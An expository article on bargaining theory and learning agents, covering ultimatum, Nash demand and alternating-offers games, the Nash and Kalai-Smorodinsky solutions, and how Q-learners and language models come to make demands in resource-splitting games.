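# Bargaining outcomes among learning AI agents that split resources

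## What bargainers divide, and how software learns to bargain

Bargaining is how two parties who would both gain from an agreement settle how to divide the gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has several models in which two rational bargainers who know each other's circumstances agree on exactly one division. Software agents can bargain too, but many of them learn what to demand through training, without anyone deriving those demands from the rules of the game.

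Two agents, A and B, have 10 units of computing time to divide. If they agree on a division, each gets its part; otherwise the time lapses and both get nothing. Does training lead them to the division that theory predicts for rational players in their position? If not, what happens instead, and how often do they get nothing?

### What there is to divide

The *surplus* is what the two sides gain together by agreeing. Here it is 10, because both sides get zero without a deal. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets without a deal. If A could find 2 units elsewhere after the talks fail, the disagreement point becomes 2 for A and 0 for B, and the surplus shrinks to 8. A's *reservation value*, the smallest share it would accept over no deal, rises from 0 to 2. A division of 6 to A and 4 to B then splits the surplus equally, because each side gets 4 more than it would without a deal.

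A price also divides a surplus. In Miklánek's lecture slides, *Bargaining*, a house owner will sell for no less than 50,000 and a buyer will pay no more than 70,000. These limits are their reservation values, and the 20,000 between them is the surplus. At a price of 55,000, the seller gains 5,000 and the buyer gains 15,000.

A *demand* is the share an agent asks for or insists on, and the *split* is the division the two agents end up with. An *impasse* is an encounter that ends without agreement although some agreement would have benefited both. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could improve it for one side without harming the other. With 10 units on the table, 5–5 is efficient, and so are 9–1 and 10–0. A division of 4–4 that leaves 2 units unused is inefficient, and an impasse wastes everything. So efficiency rules out waste but leaves the split wide open. (Theorists usually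 set the surplus to 1, so that 5 units of 10 becomes 0.5.)

### Three sets of rules

In the *ultimatum game*, A makes B one offer, and if B refuses it, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) writes the game in a form that suits learning software. The strategy of the proposer, A, is an offer $p$ between 0 and 1, and the strategy of the responder, B, is a threshold $q$, the smallest offer it will accept. If $p \ge q$, the proposer gets $1-p$ and the responder gets $p$; otherwise both get 0. For example, an offer of 0.3 gives the proposer 0.7 and the responder 0.3 if the threshold is 0.2, but leads to an impasse if the threshold is 0.4.

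Some researchers also use the name "ultimatum game" for games with less strict rules. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) let language models keep bargaining over $10 after a refusal, for up to five rounds, with the same side proposing each time. Only a refusal in the last round is final, so a responder gives up much less by refusing earlier.

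In the *Nash demand game*, both sides name a share at the same time. With 10 units to split, if A names 6 and B names 4, each gets what it asked for. If A names 6 and B names 5, the total is 11, which is more than the 10 available, and both get nothing. If A names 5 and B names 3, they get 5 and 3, and the last 2 units go to nobody.

The *alternating-offers game* comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. In the version most relevant here, delay reduces both sides' payoffs through a *discount factor*, $\delta$, which is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. A share $x$ agreed on in round $t$ is worth $\delta^{t-1}x$. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units and $\delta$ is 0.9. A proposes to keep 7, and B refuses. In the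 second round, B proposes to keep 5.5 and leave A 4.5, and A accepts. After discounting, A's share is worth 4.05 and B's is worth 4.95. B has done better than the 3 it turned down, but the delay has reduced the total value by one unit.

Experiments usually have to limit the number of bargaining rounds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used data from an alternating-offers game in which both sides got nothing if the rounds ran out. Each side had its own discount factor, which was described to the human participants as "inflation".

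### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for what a player would do at every point the game could reach. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own. Suppose B's plan in the ultimatum game is to refuse anything below 5, and A's plan is to offer 5. A would get nothing by offering less and would keep less by offering more, and B has no plan that would get it more than 5, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works with 2, 8 or any other share in place of 5, so every division of the 10 units can result from a Nash equilibrium.

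A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is stricter, because the strategies must remain best replies at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. If A offered 3, B would get 3 units by accepting and nothing by refusing, so B's plan to refuse fails this requirement, even though A's offer of 5 meant that B never had to act on it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, B accepts any positive offer, and A therefore offers next to nothing. *Sequential games*, a chapter of online notes on behavioural economics, reasons backwards from the responder's choice in a whole-dollar version of the game and finds an offer of $1, or of $0 if the responder would accept even that.

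Writers on learning agents sometimes fail to distinguish Nash equilibrium from subgame perfection. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* gives the lowest offer paired with the lowest threshold as *the* Nash equilibrium. But a middling offer paired with an equal threshold is also a Nash equilibrium, and ruling it out requires subgame perfection.

The harder test for learned rules is subgame perfection, which requires that neither agent could gain by changing its strategy after any history of play. It is also harder to run, because two agents can agree every time they meet and still have rules that fail the test after a proposal neither normally makes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) warns that frequent agreement need not imply credible, meaning subgame-perfect, rules. Its experiments train pairs of agents that take turns making either a modest or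 a demanding proposal, reconstruct the rules each pair has learned, and then check whether those rules are subgame-perfect.

The backwards reasoning also needs information. When A offers 1, it assumes that B prefers 1 to 0 and has nothing to fall back on. In a longer game, B's reply also depends on what B thinks A knows, and so on. Theorists deal with this regress by assuming *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know the fact, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

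### Learning what to ask for

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For a bargaining agent, the natural reward is the share it receives. Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy may start close to random, and it improves by trial and error.

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest ways to do this. The agent keeps a running estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action $a$ earns. After taking the action and receiving reward $r$, it moves the estimate a little way toward what just happened:

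$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q(a)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Say $\alpha$ is 0.1, and A starts with an estimate of 4 both for demanding 5 and for demanding 7. A demands 7 five times, and its partners refuse every time. The estimate for 7 falls to 3.6 after the first refusal and to about 2.4 after the fifth. Then A demands 5, gets it, and that estimate rises to 4.1. From here on A mostly demands 5. In games with several rounds the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each situation, and the target $r$ becomes $r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$: the reward now, plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation $s'$ that follows. (Learning researchers write $\gamma$ where bargaining theorists write $\delta$.)

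A also has to try actions that currently look worse, or it will never find out that it was wrong about them. The usual method is to pick at random with some small probability, $\epsilon$, and to pick the best-looking action otherwise. How much an agent explores can determine what it learns. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) shows this in a non-bargaining game where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. When two Q-learners began by acting entirely at random, they almost always learned to cooperate unconditionally. When they began with $\epsilon$ at 0.02, the rule they learned depended on the starting values in their tables. An initial bias in a bargaining agent could plausibly persist in the same way.

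The other difficulty is that the partner may also be learning. In *self-play*, an agent trains or plays against copies of itself, or against partners that trained together with it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can correctly treat its partner as a fixed part of the environment while the partner's policy is frozen, but not when both change at once. A Nash equilibrium is then a pair of policies at which neither agent can do better by changing only its own, but in general two learners aren't guaranteed to reach one. Reaching one is also weak evidence that they did well. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if they go to one event, 1 and 2 if they go to the other, and 0 each if they split up. Going together to either event is an equilibrium,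 but so is a pair of random choices that gives each player an average payoff of only 2/3.

According to Garrido-Merchán, self-play usually reaches a weaker condition called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither agent would have earned more over the whole run by sticking to a single fixed action. Two agents that alternate between 6–4 and 4–6 splits in the Nash demand game satisfy this condition. Each averages 5, while always demanding 4 would have earned 4, and always demanding 6 would have earned an average of 3 because the two demands would have been compatible only half the time.

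*Cross-play* is play between agents that trained separately. Suppose that in one training run A learns to demand 6 and its partner 4, and that in another run A learns to demand 4 and its partner 6. Both pairs agree every time. But if the two agents that learned to demand 6 play each other, they get nothing, because their demands add up to 12, which is more than there is to split.

### Where a language model's demand comes from

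A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. From that text it can learn how people haggle and how textbooks say they should, since descriptions of well-studied games are, as Shapira and colleagues note, abundant in training data. At this stage, the model will make a demand if asked to continue a negotiation, even though it has never been rewarded for the share it gets.

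Developers then usually train the model on human preferences, using people's judgments of its answers to shift it toward the kind they approve of, which tend to be cooperative and fair. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models from before and after this step on how well they predicted real human decisions. The earlier versions predicted better in 213 comparisons on multi-round games and the later versions in 22. In bargaining alone, the split was 75 to 4. The later versions did better in one-shot games, and their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. This evidence is indirect, because predicting what a person will accept is a different task from making a demand, but it suggests that preference training changes how a model treats an offer and pulls it toward conduct that people endorse.

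A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to bargain, with the share it wins as the reward. This works broadly as it does for the Q-learner, except that the action is a message and training adjusts the model's weights instead of a small table.

Finally, the prompt a model receives at the moment of play can affect how it bargains. Yadav and colleagues told models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to be greedy, fair or selfless, and ran 2,700 games. The models almost always chose moves that suited the assigned character, but the shares of greedy and selfless agents were less extreme than the study's benchmarks. For proposers, these were at least 70% of the money for a greedy agent and at most 30% for a selfless one. The researchers hypothesize that preference training makes the models' behaviour less extreme. Models also differ from one another when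 they are assigned no character. In an ultimatum game in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), GPT-4o's offers centred on about 40 coins, Claude's peaked at 50, and Gemini offered almost exclusively 40.

### Computed and trained demands

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates two questions: whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes, and whether the theory predicts what players actually do. The second question is wide open for trained agents, because their demands are habits learned in earlier encounters, while a rational bargainer computes its demand from the current surplus, disagreement point, discount factors and rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) makes a similar distinction between methods. Dynamic programming calculates a solution exactly, which requires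 a model of how the environment works and what rewards it gives. Reinforcement learning relies only on sampled experience, and can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong.

If A can again get 2 units elsewhere and is the responder in an ultimatum game, a calculating A refuses an offer of 1 because it can get 2 by walking out. An A that trained without an alternative has learned that 1 beats 0, so it accepts. Training can fix this if A observes its alternative and encounters many different values of it. The policy may then come to imitate the calculation over the range it has seen. The distinction between calculating and learned behavior is even less clear for language models, since a model can write out the backward reasoning before it answers. Only experiments can settle whether its demand then follows from that reasoning.

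Habit can also work in an agent's favour. Subgame perfection rules out B's threat to refuse 3 because a rational B would take the money. But a B that training has left with a fixed threshold of 4 will refuse and lose the 3, because it does not recalculate when it gets the offer. A proposer that trains against this B long enough learns to offer 4.

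## The splits that game theory predicts, and the assumptions that make them unique

In an ultimatum game over whole units, working backwards shows that B, the responder, gets either one unit or nothing. If the surplus is perfectly divisible, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the whole surplus to A, the proposer, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) prove in *Modeling Bargaining*. B accepts any positive offer. A therefore never makes one in equilibrium, because B would also accept half as much. So A offers zero, and B must accept it, because otherwise A would do better with a tiny positive offer.

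Small changes to the rules greatly affect the predicted split. Suppose that a refusal leads to another round, up to some final round, and that delay carries no penalty. Whichever side proposes in the final round then gets everything, because it can refuse every earlier offer and wait. In the five-round game that Yadav and colleagues gave to language models, the same side always proposes, so in theory the responder gains nothing from being able to refuse four times without penalty.

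Osborne and Rubinstein show that without a final round, if A makes every offer and delay still doesn't reduce payoffs, every split is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so is endless disagreement. B can hold out for 4 of 10 units, for example, and lose nothing by waiting. But if both sides discount later payoffs, A again gets everything, even if A is much less patient than B.

### Taking turns

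Rubinstein's alternating-offers game has no final round, so there is no end to work back from. It does repeat itself, though: with equal discount factors, whoever proposes is always in the same position. Call the proposer's share $s$. If B refuses A's offer, B proposes next and gets $s$ one round later, which is worth $\delta s$ now. A should offer exactly that much, because B would refuse less and A has no reason to give more. So

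$$1 - s = \delta s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

At a $\delta$ of 0.9 the proposer keeps 0.526 of the total, so with 10 units to divide, A should ask for 5.26 and B should accept at once. The advantage of going first shrinks as the players become more patient. Garrido-Merchán calculates a proposer's share of two thirds at a $\delta$ of 0.5 and 0.5025 at a $\delta$ of 0.99.

This calculation assumes that the proposer gets the same share every time, so it doesn't rule out a more elaborate pair of strategies that supports a different split. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Shaked and Sutton that does. Let $M$ be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and $m$ the least. B cannot get more than $\delta M$ by refusing, so A can always secure at least $1-\delta M$. B can get at least $\delta m$ by refusing,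 which leaves A at most $1-\delta m$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9. Since $M$ is at most 1, $m$ is at least 0.1. Then $M$ is at most 0.91, so $m$ is at least 0.181, and repeating these steps makes both bounds converge to about 0.526.

The intermediate numbers are the first proposer's exact shares in games with a limit on rounds. The share is 1 with one round, 0.1 with two, 0.91 with three and 0.181 with four. Binmore and colleagues show that these shares approach the unlimited game's share of 0.526 as the limit grows, but convergence can be slow. The share is still 0.343 with ten rounds and 0.691 with eleven. If an experiment stops after four rounds and the agents know it, the right benchmark is 0.181 rather than 0.526.

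The two sides may also differ in patience. Let $x$ be A's share when A proposes and $y$ be B's share when B proposes. Each proposer leaves the other just what it would get by waiting:

$$1-x = \delta_B\, y, \qquad 1-y = \delta_A\, x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}.$$

With discount factors of 0.95 for A and 0.9 for B, A gets 0.69 of the resource if it makes the first offer and 0.655 if B does, so patience matters far more here than the first move. If the rounds become very short while each side's patience per hour stays the same, A gets about 0.673 whoever starts.

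The predicted split also depends on whether each round of delay reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount or by a fraction. Rubinstein solved the fixed-cost case too. If each round costs A 0.01 and B 0.02, and A proposes first, A gets the entire surplus. If each round instead costs A 0.02 and B 0.01, A gets 0.01. When the costs are equal, there are again many equilibria, and Binmore and colleagues note that if the cost is no more than a third of the surplus, the players in some of these equilibria refuse offers before they agree. A designer who charges agents a fee per round therefore sets up a very different game from one who discounts their rewards.

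### Nash's axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed conditions that an agreement between rational bargainers should satisfy and proved that only one agreement satisfies them all. He did not model the bargaining procedure. He measured outcomes in *utilities*, numbers for how much a side values an outcome, scaled so that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results. A reinforcement learner that maximises its average reward treats the reward as a utility in this sense. Each possible agreement is then a pair of utilities, one for each side, and failing to agree gives both sides zero. Nash assumed that the set of these pairs is convex, meaning it has no dents, because the two sides can always agree to draw lots between two agreements.

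There are four conditions, or axioms. The agreement must be efficient. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must get the same utility. Changing the units in which one side's utility is measured must not change the agreement. (Nash built this into his definition of utility and didn't number it as an axiom.) Finally, if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one is still there, it must remain the choice. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Together the axioms pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains,

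$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B),$$

where $u$ is a side's utility from the agreement and $d$ its utility at the disagreement point.

The proof first rescales the utilities so that the point with the greatest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) toward such a point would raise the product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set that has (1, 1) on its edge. In that larger set, the solution must be (1, 1) by efficiency and symmetry. Returning to the smaller set removes only points other than (1, 1), so by independence the solution stays the same.

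In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball goes to Jack even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because leaving it with Bill would change the gains to 14 and 4 and lower the product to 56. When both sides value money at its face value, the formula gives them equal profits.

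### One problem, three answers

Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which A values its share $x$ at $x$, B values the remainder at its square root, $\sqrt{1-x}$, and both get zero without a deal. B is risk-averse, so it prefers half the surplus for certain to a coin toss for all of it. The Nash product, $x\sqrt{1-x}$, is greatest when $2(1-x) = x$, so A gets two thirds. Because of its risk aversion, B gets a sixth of the surplus less than it would from an equal division.

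*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. This solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Here each side could reach a utility of at most 1, so the solution sets $x = \sqrt{1-x}$, and A gets 0.618. A designer might instead want to maximize the sum of utilities, $x + \sqrt{1-x}$, which gives A 0.75.

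| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.236 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 1.244 |
| Greatest sum | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 1.250 |

The split with the greatest total utility depends on the units in which each agent's utility is measured. Doubling B's utilities makes this split give A nothing, but doesn't change the other two solutions. This matters in practice when developers use such formulas as training targets.

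According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, the two solutions share efficiency, symmetry and freedom of scale. Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up freedom of scale, because doubling B's utilities also doubles the most B could gain, so the fractions don't change. The solutions differ only in the fourth axiom, which is independence for Nash and *monotonicity* for Kalai and Smorodinsky. Roughly, monotonicity means that if new options allow B at least as much as before at every level of A's utility, B must not end up worse off.

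Nash's formula can violate this. Suppose the efficient agreements, written as utilities for A and B, run in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). Nash's formula picks (0.75, 0.75). New options then move the efficient agreements to a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any utility A gets, the most B can get is now at least as high as before. But Nash's formula now picks (1, 0.7), where the product of the utilities is greatest, so B drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides 0.769 on the new line.

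Independence has the opposite appeal, because it keeps the split unchanged when the only options removed are ones the agents would not have chosen. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of computing time, each agent's payoff is the number of units it gets, and A can use no more than 7. Under Nash's formula, they still divide the units 5–5. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A gets 4.12 and B gets 5.88, about 59% of the most each could get. I don't see how logic alone could settle whether a limit that never binds should weaken A's claim.

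### Making the demand game give one answer

In the Nash demand game, if A names 0.7, B can do no better than name 0.3, and if B names 0.3, A can do no better than name 0.7. The same is true of every other pair of demands that adds up to 1, so there is a continuum of equilibria, one for each way of dividing the surplus. In one further equilibrium, both sides demand everything and get nothing. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out any of these equilibria, because both sides move at once and no later move exists to test a threat.

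Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution a second time from a model of negotiation. The model had too many equilibria, and in the version published in 1953 he dealt with this by "smoothing" the game. One way to read the smoothing is that neither side knows exactly how large the surplus is, so demands that add up to slightly more than 1 will probably still fit within it, and demands that add up to much more almost certainly won't.

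In a 0.7–0.3 split, either side gains 0.01 by asking for 0.01 more if the demands still fit. But A risks losing 0.7 and B only 0.3, so B has more reason to push and A has more reason to back down. These incentives balance only when both sides have the same amount to lose, at 50–50. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, builds a separate bargaining model on the same intuition and also gets 50–50 in the symmetric case.

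For example, suppose two demands with total $t$ are compatible with probability $e^{-(t-1)^2/0.01}$ when $t$ is above 1, and are always compatible otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each side asks for about 0.505, and the demands are compatible about 99% of the time. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach one half. With other utilities, they approach the split that maximizes the Nash product.

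Luce and Raiffa, in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, accepted the mathematics of Nash's smoothing but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). Duman and Trockel object that the smoothing treats the two sides alike, so the equal split depends on the assumption that the bargainers face equal uncertainty. If excessive demands reduce A's expected payoff at a different rate from B's, the same method singles out an unequal split. They prove that for every efficient split in which both sides get something, some such smoothing singles it out.

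### How alternating offers lead to Nash's product

Nash derived his solution from axioms about reasonable agreements, without modelling who proposes when. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects that solution to two alternating-offers games like Rubinstein's, which don't assume those axioms. In one game the sides want to settle because they dislike delay, and in the other because the talks might break down. In each game, the unique equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the motive to settle becomes negligible.

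The square-root case shows why. Let both sides discount by $\delta$. A keeps $x$ when it proposes, and B leaves A with $y$ when B proposes. Each responder must be indifferent between accepting and waiting:

$$y = \delta x, \qquad \sqrt{1-x} = \delta\sqrt{1-y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1-\delta^2}{1-\delta^3}.$$

A gets 0.701 when $\delta$ is 0.9 and 0.670 when $\delta$ is 0.99, and its share tends to two thirds, the share given by Nash's formula. The two conditions also imply that $x\sqrt{1-x} = y\sqrt{1-y}$, so A's proposal and B's proposal have the same Nash product and lie on opposite sides of its peak. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the proposals move closer together, and they can only meet at the peak.

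The theories don't always agree. If the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.9 and each side values its share at face value, alternating offers give the more patient side about two thirds, even when the rounds are very short. Nash's formula, applied directly to the shares, gives each side half because it doesn't include patience.

### What an equal split cannot reveal

Suppose two trained agents with the same rewards, patience and fallback settle on 5–5. Nash's formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Rasmusen's model all give that split, and alternating offers come close to it if the agents are patient. A fairness norm or a habit of naming round numbers would also produce it, so the result is no evidence for any of these explanations over the others. The ultimatum game is an exception, because its rules favour the proposer so strongly that theory and fairness predict different splits even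 when the players are otherwise identical.

To tell the theories apart, an experiment has to make the two sides different enough for the predictions to differ measurably. The square-root case is easy to build, since a designer can set B's reward to the square root of its share, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky answers then differ by only 0.049. If the agents can choose only tenths of the surplus, the product and the sum of their rewards are both greatest at 0.7, so the experiment can't distinguish maximizing the product from maximizing the sum.

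A fallback can separate the theories more clearly if the designer specifies when the agent can use it. If A can get 2 units elsewhere and this counts as its disagreement point, Nash's formula splits the 10 units 6–4. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe an alternating-offers game in which a side can leave for its outside option after refusing an offer. In that game the 2 units change nothing, because A would get far more by staying and its threat to leave isn't credible. At a $\delta$ of 0.9, A still gets 5.26 when it goes first. If B had 6 units available elsewhere, A would have to offer 6 and keep 4. If a side can leave only after the *other* side refuses its offer, Shaked showed that the game has multiple equilibria again.

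Coarse menus of demands can also make the predicted split non-unique. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that if two sides divide a dollar in whole cents and $\delta$ is above 0.99, alternating offers can lead to any division. Each side loses less by waiting a round than by making the smallest possible concession, so both can hold out. With ten indivisible units, the same argument needs only a $\delta$ above 0.9. They don't worry much about this, because they think real bargainers usually distinguish shares more finely than degrees of patience. But for a learning agent with a short menu of demands and a discount factor of 0.95, the shares are too coarse relative to its patience, so the theory has no unique prediction to test.

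### What each premise contributes

*Known payoffs* let A work out the least that B will accept. Osborne and Rubinstein think the experiments that contradict the ultimatum prediction are evidence against the assumed payoffs more than against subgame perfection, because people may care about fairness or take a low offer as an insult. A software agent's designer sets its rewards, but the prediction still requires each agent to know the other's. Agents lack this knowledge in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), where neither side knows the other's reservation price.

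A unique split also requires fixed payoffs while the sides disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let these payoffs depend on a game that the two sides play in every round without a deal. Fully rational players can then have many subgame-perfect equilibria, some with delayed agreement.

Shaked and Sutton's proof relies on common knowledge of rationality to narrow the bounds on the proposer's share. Each step needs another layer of A knowing what B knows about A. At a $\delta$ of 0.9, it takes nineteen passes through the two inequalities to bring the upper bound within 0.01 of the proposer's equilibrium share. Bargainers who stop after the second lower bound know only that the proposer should get between 0.181 and 0.91. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, economists before Nash tended to attribute the outcome to "bargaining ability", and von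 Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, expected it to depend on psychological traits outside the model. Later theorists showed that even a small chance of facing an obstinate opponent can change the result.

Subgame perfection adds the requirement that both sides play rationally even after moves that the equilibrium rules out. Suppose A's equilibrium offer is 50–50, but A has demanded 60–40 every time so far. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein find it hard to justify assuming that B still expects 50–50 next time. Their uniqueness proof doesn't assume this, but in the only equilibrium it allows, B does still expect 50–50. An agent that ignored a trained opponent's past demands in this way would usually forecast poorly, because those demands are the best available evidence of what the opponent has learned.

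The prediction of a unique split assumes that players can't make binding commitments, which would be the simplest way to win. If A could bind itself to accept no less than 0.7, B could do no better than accept 0.3. The same is true of any other figure, so every split would be possible again. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that people can often make such commitments. That doubt is less persuasive for software, because if training has left a policy with a fixed threshold, its opponent can't dismiss the threat to refuse as a bluff.

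Nash's axioms are also assumptions. Without symmetry, the others allow a family of solutions that weight the two players' gains differently, and Duman and Trockel argue that assuming symmetry requires a justification, such as equity. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes Nash's independence axiom as long criticized and proposes solutions that bridge Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

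According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), Roth showed in 1977 that Nash's result still holds if the efficiency assumption is replaced by a requirement that both sides gain something from the agreement. In 1979 he weakened this to requiring only that neither side loses. The remaining axioms then allow exactly two solutions, Nash's split and no agreement.

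## Learning to make and answer a single offer

People who play the ultimatum game rarely divide the money as backward induction predicts. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that most proposers in experiments offer 40% to 50% of the total and that responders often refuse offers below 20%. *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) gives the usual range of offers as 20% to 50%. Refusals are harder to explain than generous offers, because a proposer who expects refusals has a selfish reason to offer more than the minimum.

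People may refuse low offers because they care about fairness. Two papers from 1995, Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* and Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's *Learning to Be Imperfect*, showed that players who care only about money could also reach similar outcomes by learning from experience. In both models, responders can go on refusing low offers because refusing costs them very little.

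### Why refusal survives

Suppose A has 10 units to divide, and B refuses any offer below 4. If A always offers 4, B never has to refuse, so it has no experience that would lead it to accept less. If A tests B by offering 3 and B refuses, A loses the 6 units it would have kept by offering 4, while B loses only the 3 it turned down. Because A loses more from the refusal, it learns faster.

In Roth and Erev's model, a player has a number called a propensity for each action, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each game, the player adds its payoff to the propensity of the action it took. Suppose A starts with a propensity of 10 for offering 5 and 10 for offering 1. B always accepts 5, and starts with propensities of 10 for accepting an offer of 1 and 10 for refusing it. If A offers 5, its propensity for that offer rises to 15, and its probability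 of making it again rises from 50% to 60%. If A offers 1 and B accepts, B's propensity to accept rises only to 11, and its probability of accepting next time rises from 50% to 52%. If B refuses, no propensity changes. At this stage, offering 1 earns A 4.5 on average, compared with 5 for offering 5, so A tends to drift toward offering 5 before B has learned much about low offers. The propensities also keep growing, so each new payoff matters less than the last.

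Roth and Erev compared the ultimatum game with two other games that have similar subgame-perfect equilibria. With practice, people approached the equilibrium in those two games but not in the ultimatum game. The same family of learning models matched their behaviour in all three. The models differed in their predictions for the very long run, but Roth and Erev thought the medium term mattered more for predicting what people do.

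Gale, Binmore and Samuelson modelled a large population of proposers and another of responders. Strategies that earn more than their population's average spread, while a small inflow of players who choose at random keeps every strategy present. Suppose proposers offer either 5 or 1 out of 10, and half of the responders refuse 1. Offering 1 then earns a proposer 0.5 less per game on average than offering 5, so low offers become rare. If one offer in a hundred is still low, a responder who refuses low offers loses only 0.01 per game. That loss may be too small to eliminate refusal faster than random newcomers reintroduce it, and offering 1 doesn't earn more than offering 5 until fewer than 4/9 of responders refuse it. The researchers argued that responders are likely to behave more randomly than proposers because they lose less from their mistakes, which makes it easier for refusal to last.

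Population models often assume that players copy others who earn more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which copying explained about 62% of people's strategic choices, and proposes reinforcement learning as an alternative. Reinforcement learning is usually the more natural model for software agents, since they train on their own rewards.

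### A responder that learns to take anything

Under some kinds of learning, agents stop refusing low offers. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, had two reinforcement learners divide 63 units repeatedly. A made the offers and kept an average of what each had earned. B answered them and kept two averages for every possible offer, one for accepting and one for refusing. Neither remembered the previous round. In every run, A's offers settled on a number below 10, though not always the same one.

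B gave in because of the design. B's estimate for refusing stayed at 0, so after accepting an offer of 3 once, it valued accepting at 3 and would refuse such an offer again only when it explored. B had no established habit of refusing, and A's random exploration kept giving B low offers to learn from.

When Zhong and colleagues instead fixed B's threshold at 40 out of 100, A learned to offer 40. They also tried a threshold that rotated between 40, 50 and 60. A couldn't track the rotation without memory, and it settled on 60, the best constant offer. Offering 60 leaves A with 40 in every round, while offering 50 would fail every third round and earn A an average of 33.

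Offers rose to 55 or 56, apparently out of 100, when both agents learned together and remembered the last move. But the programmers built part of this result into B's rule. Whenever B accepted an offer, it automatically made that amount its next threshold, so A could never lower its offer without a refusal. B used what it had learned only when setting a new threshold after a refusal. Zhong and colleagues did not establish why the offers settled at 55 or 56 instead of 50, or whether the initial random choices mattered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learners discover fairness for themselves, though it shows how memory lets a responder punish a falling offer.

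### Following the leader, with a penalty

Kamp and colleagues prove a more general result about where learning leads. In their version of the game, A picks an offer and B picks a threshold at the same time, both from a menu of equally spaced shares such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Both agents use an algorithm called *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and it favours the actions with the highest totals, subject to a penalty that stops it from jumping to the current leader too readily:

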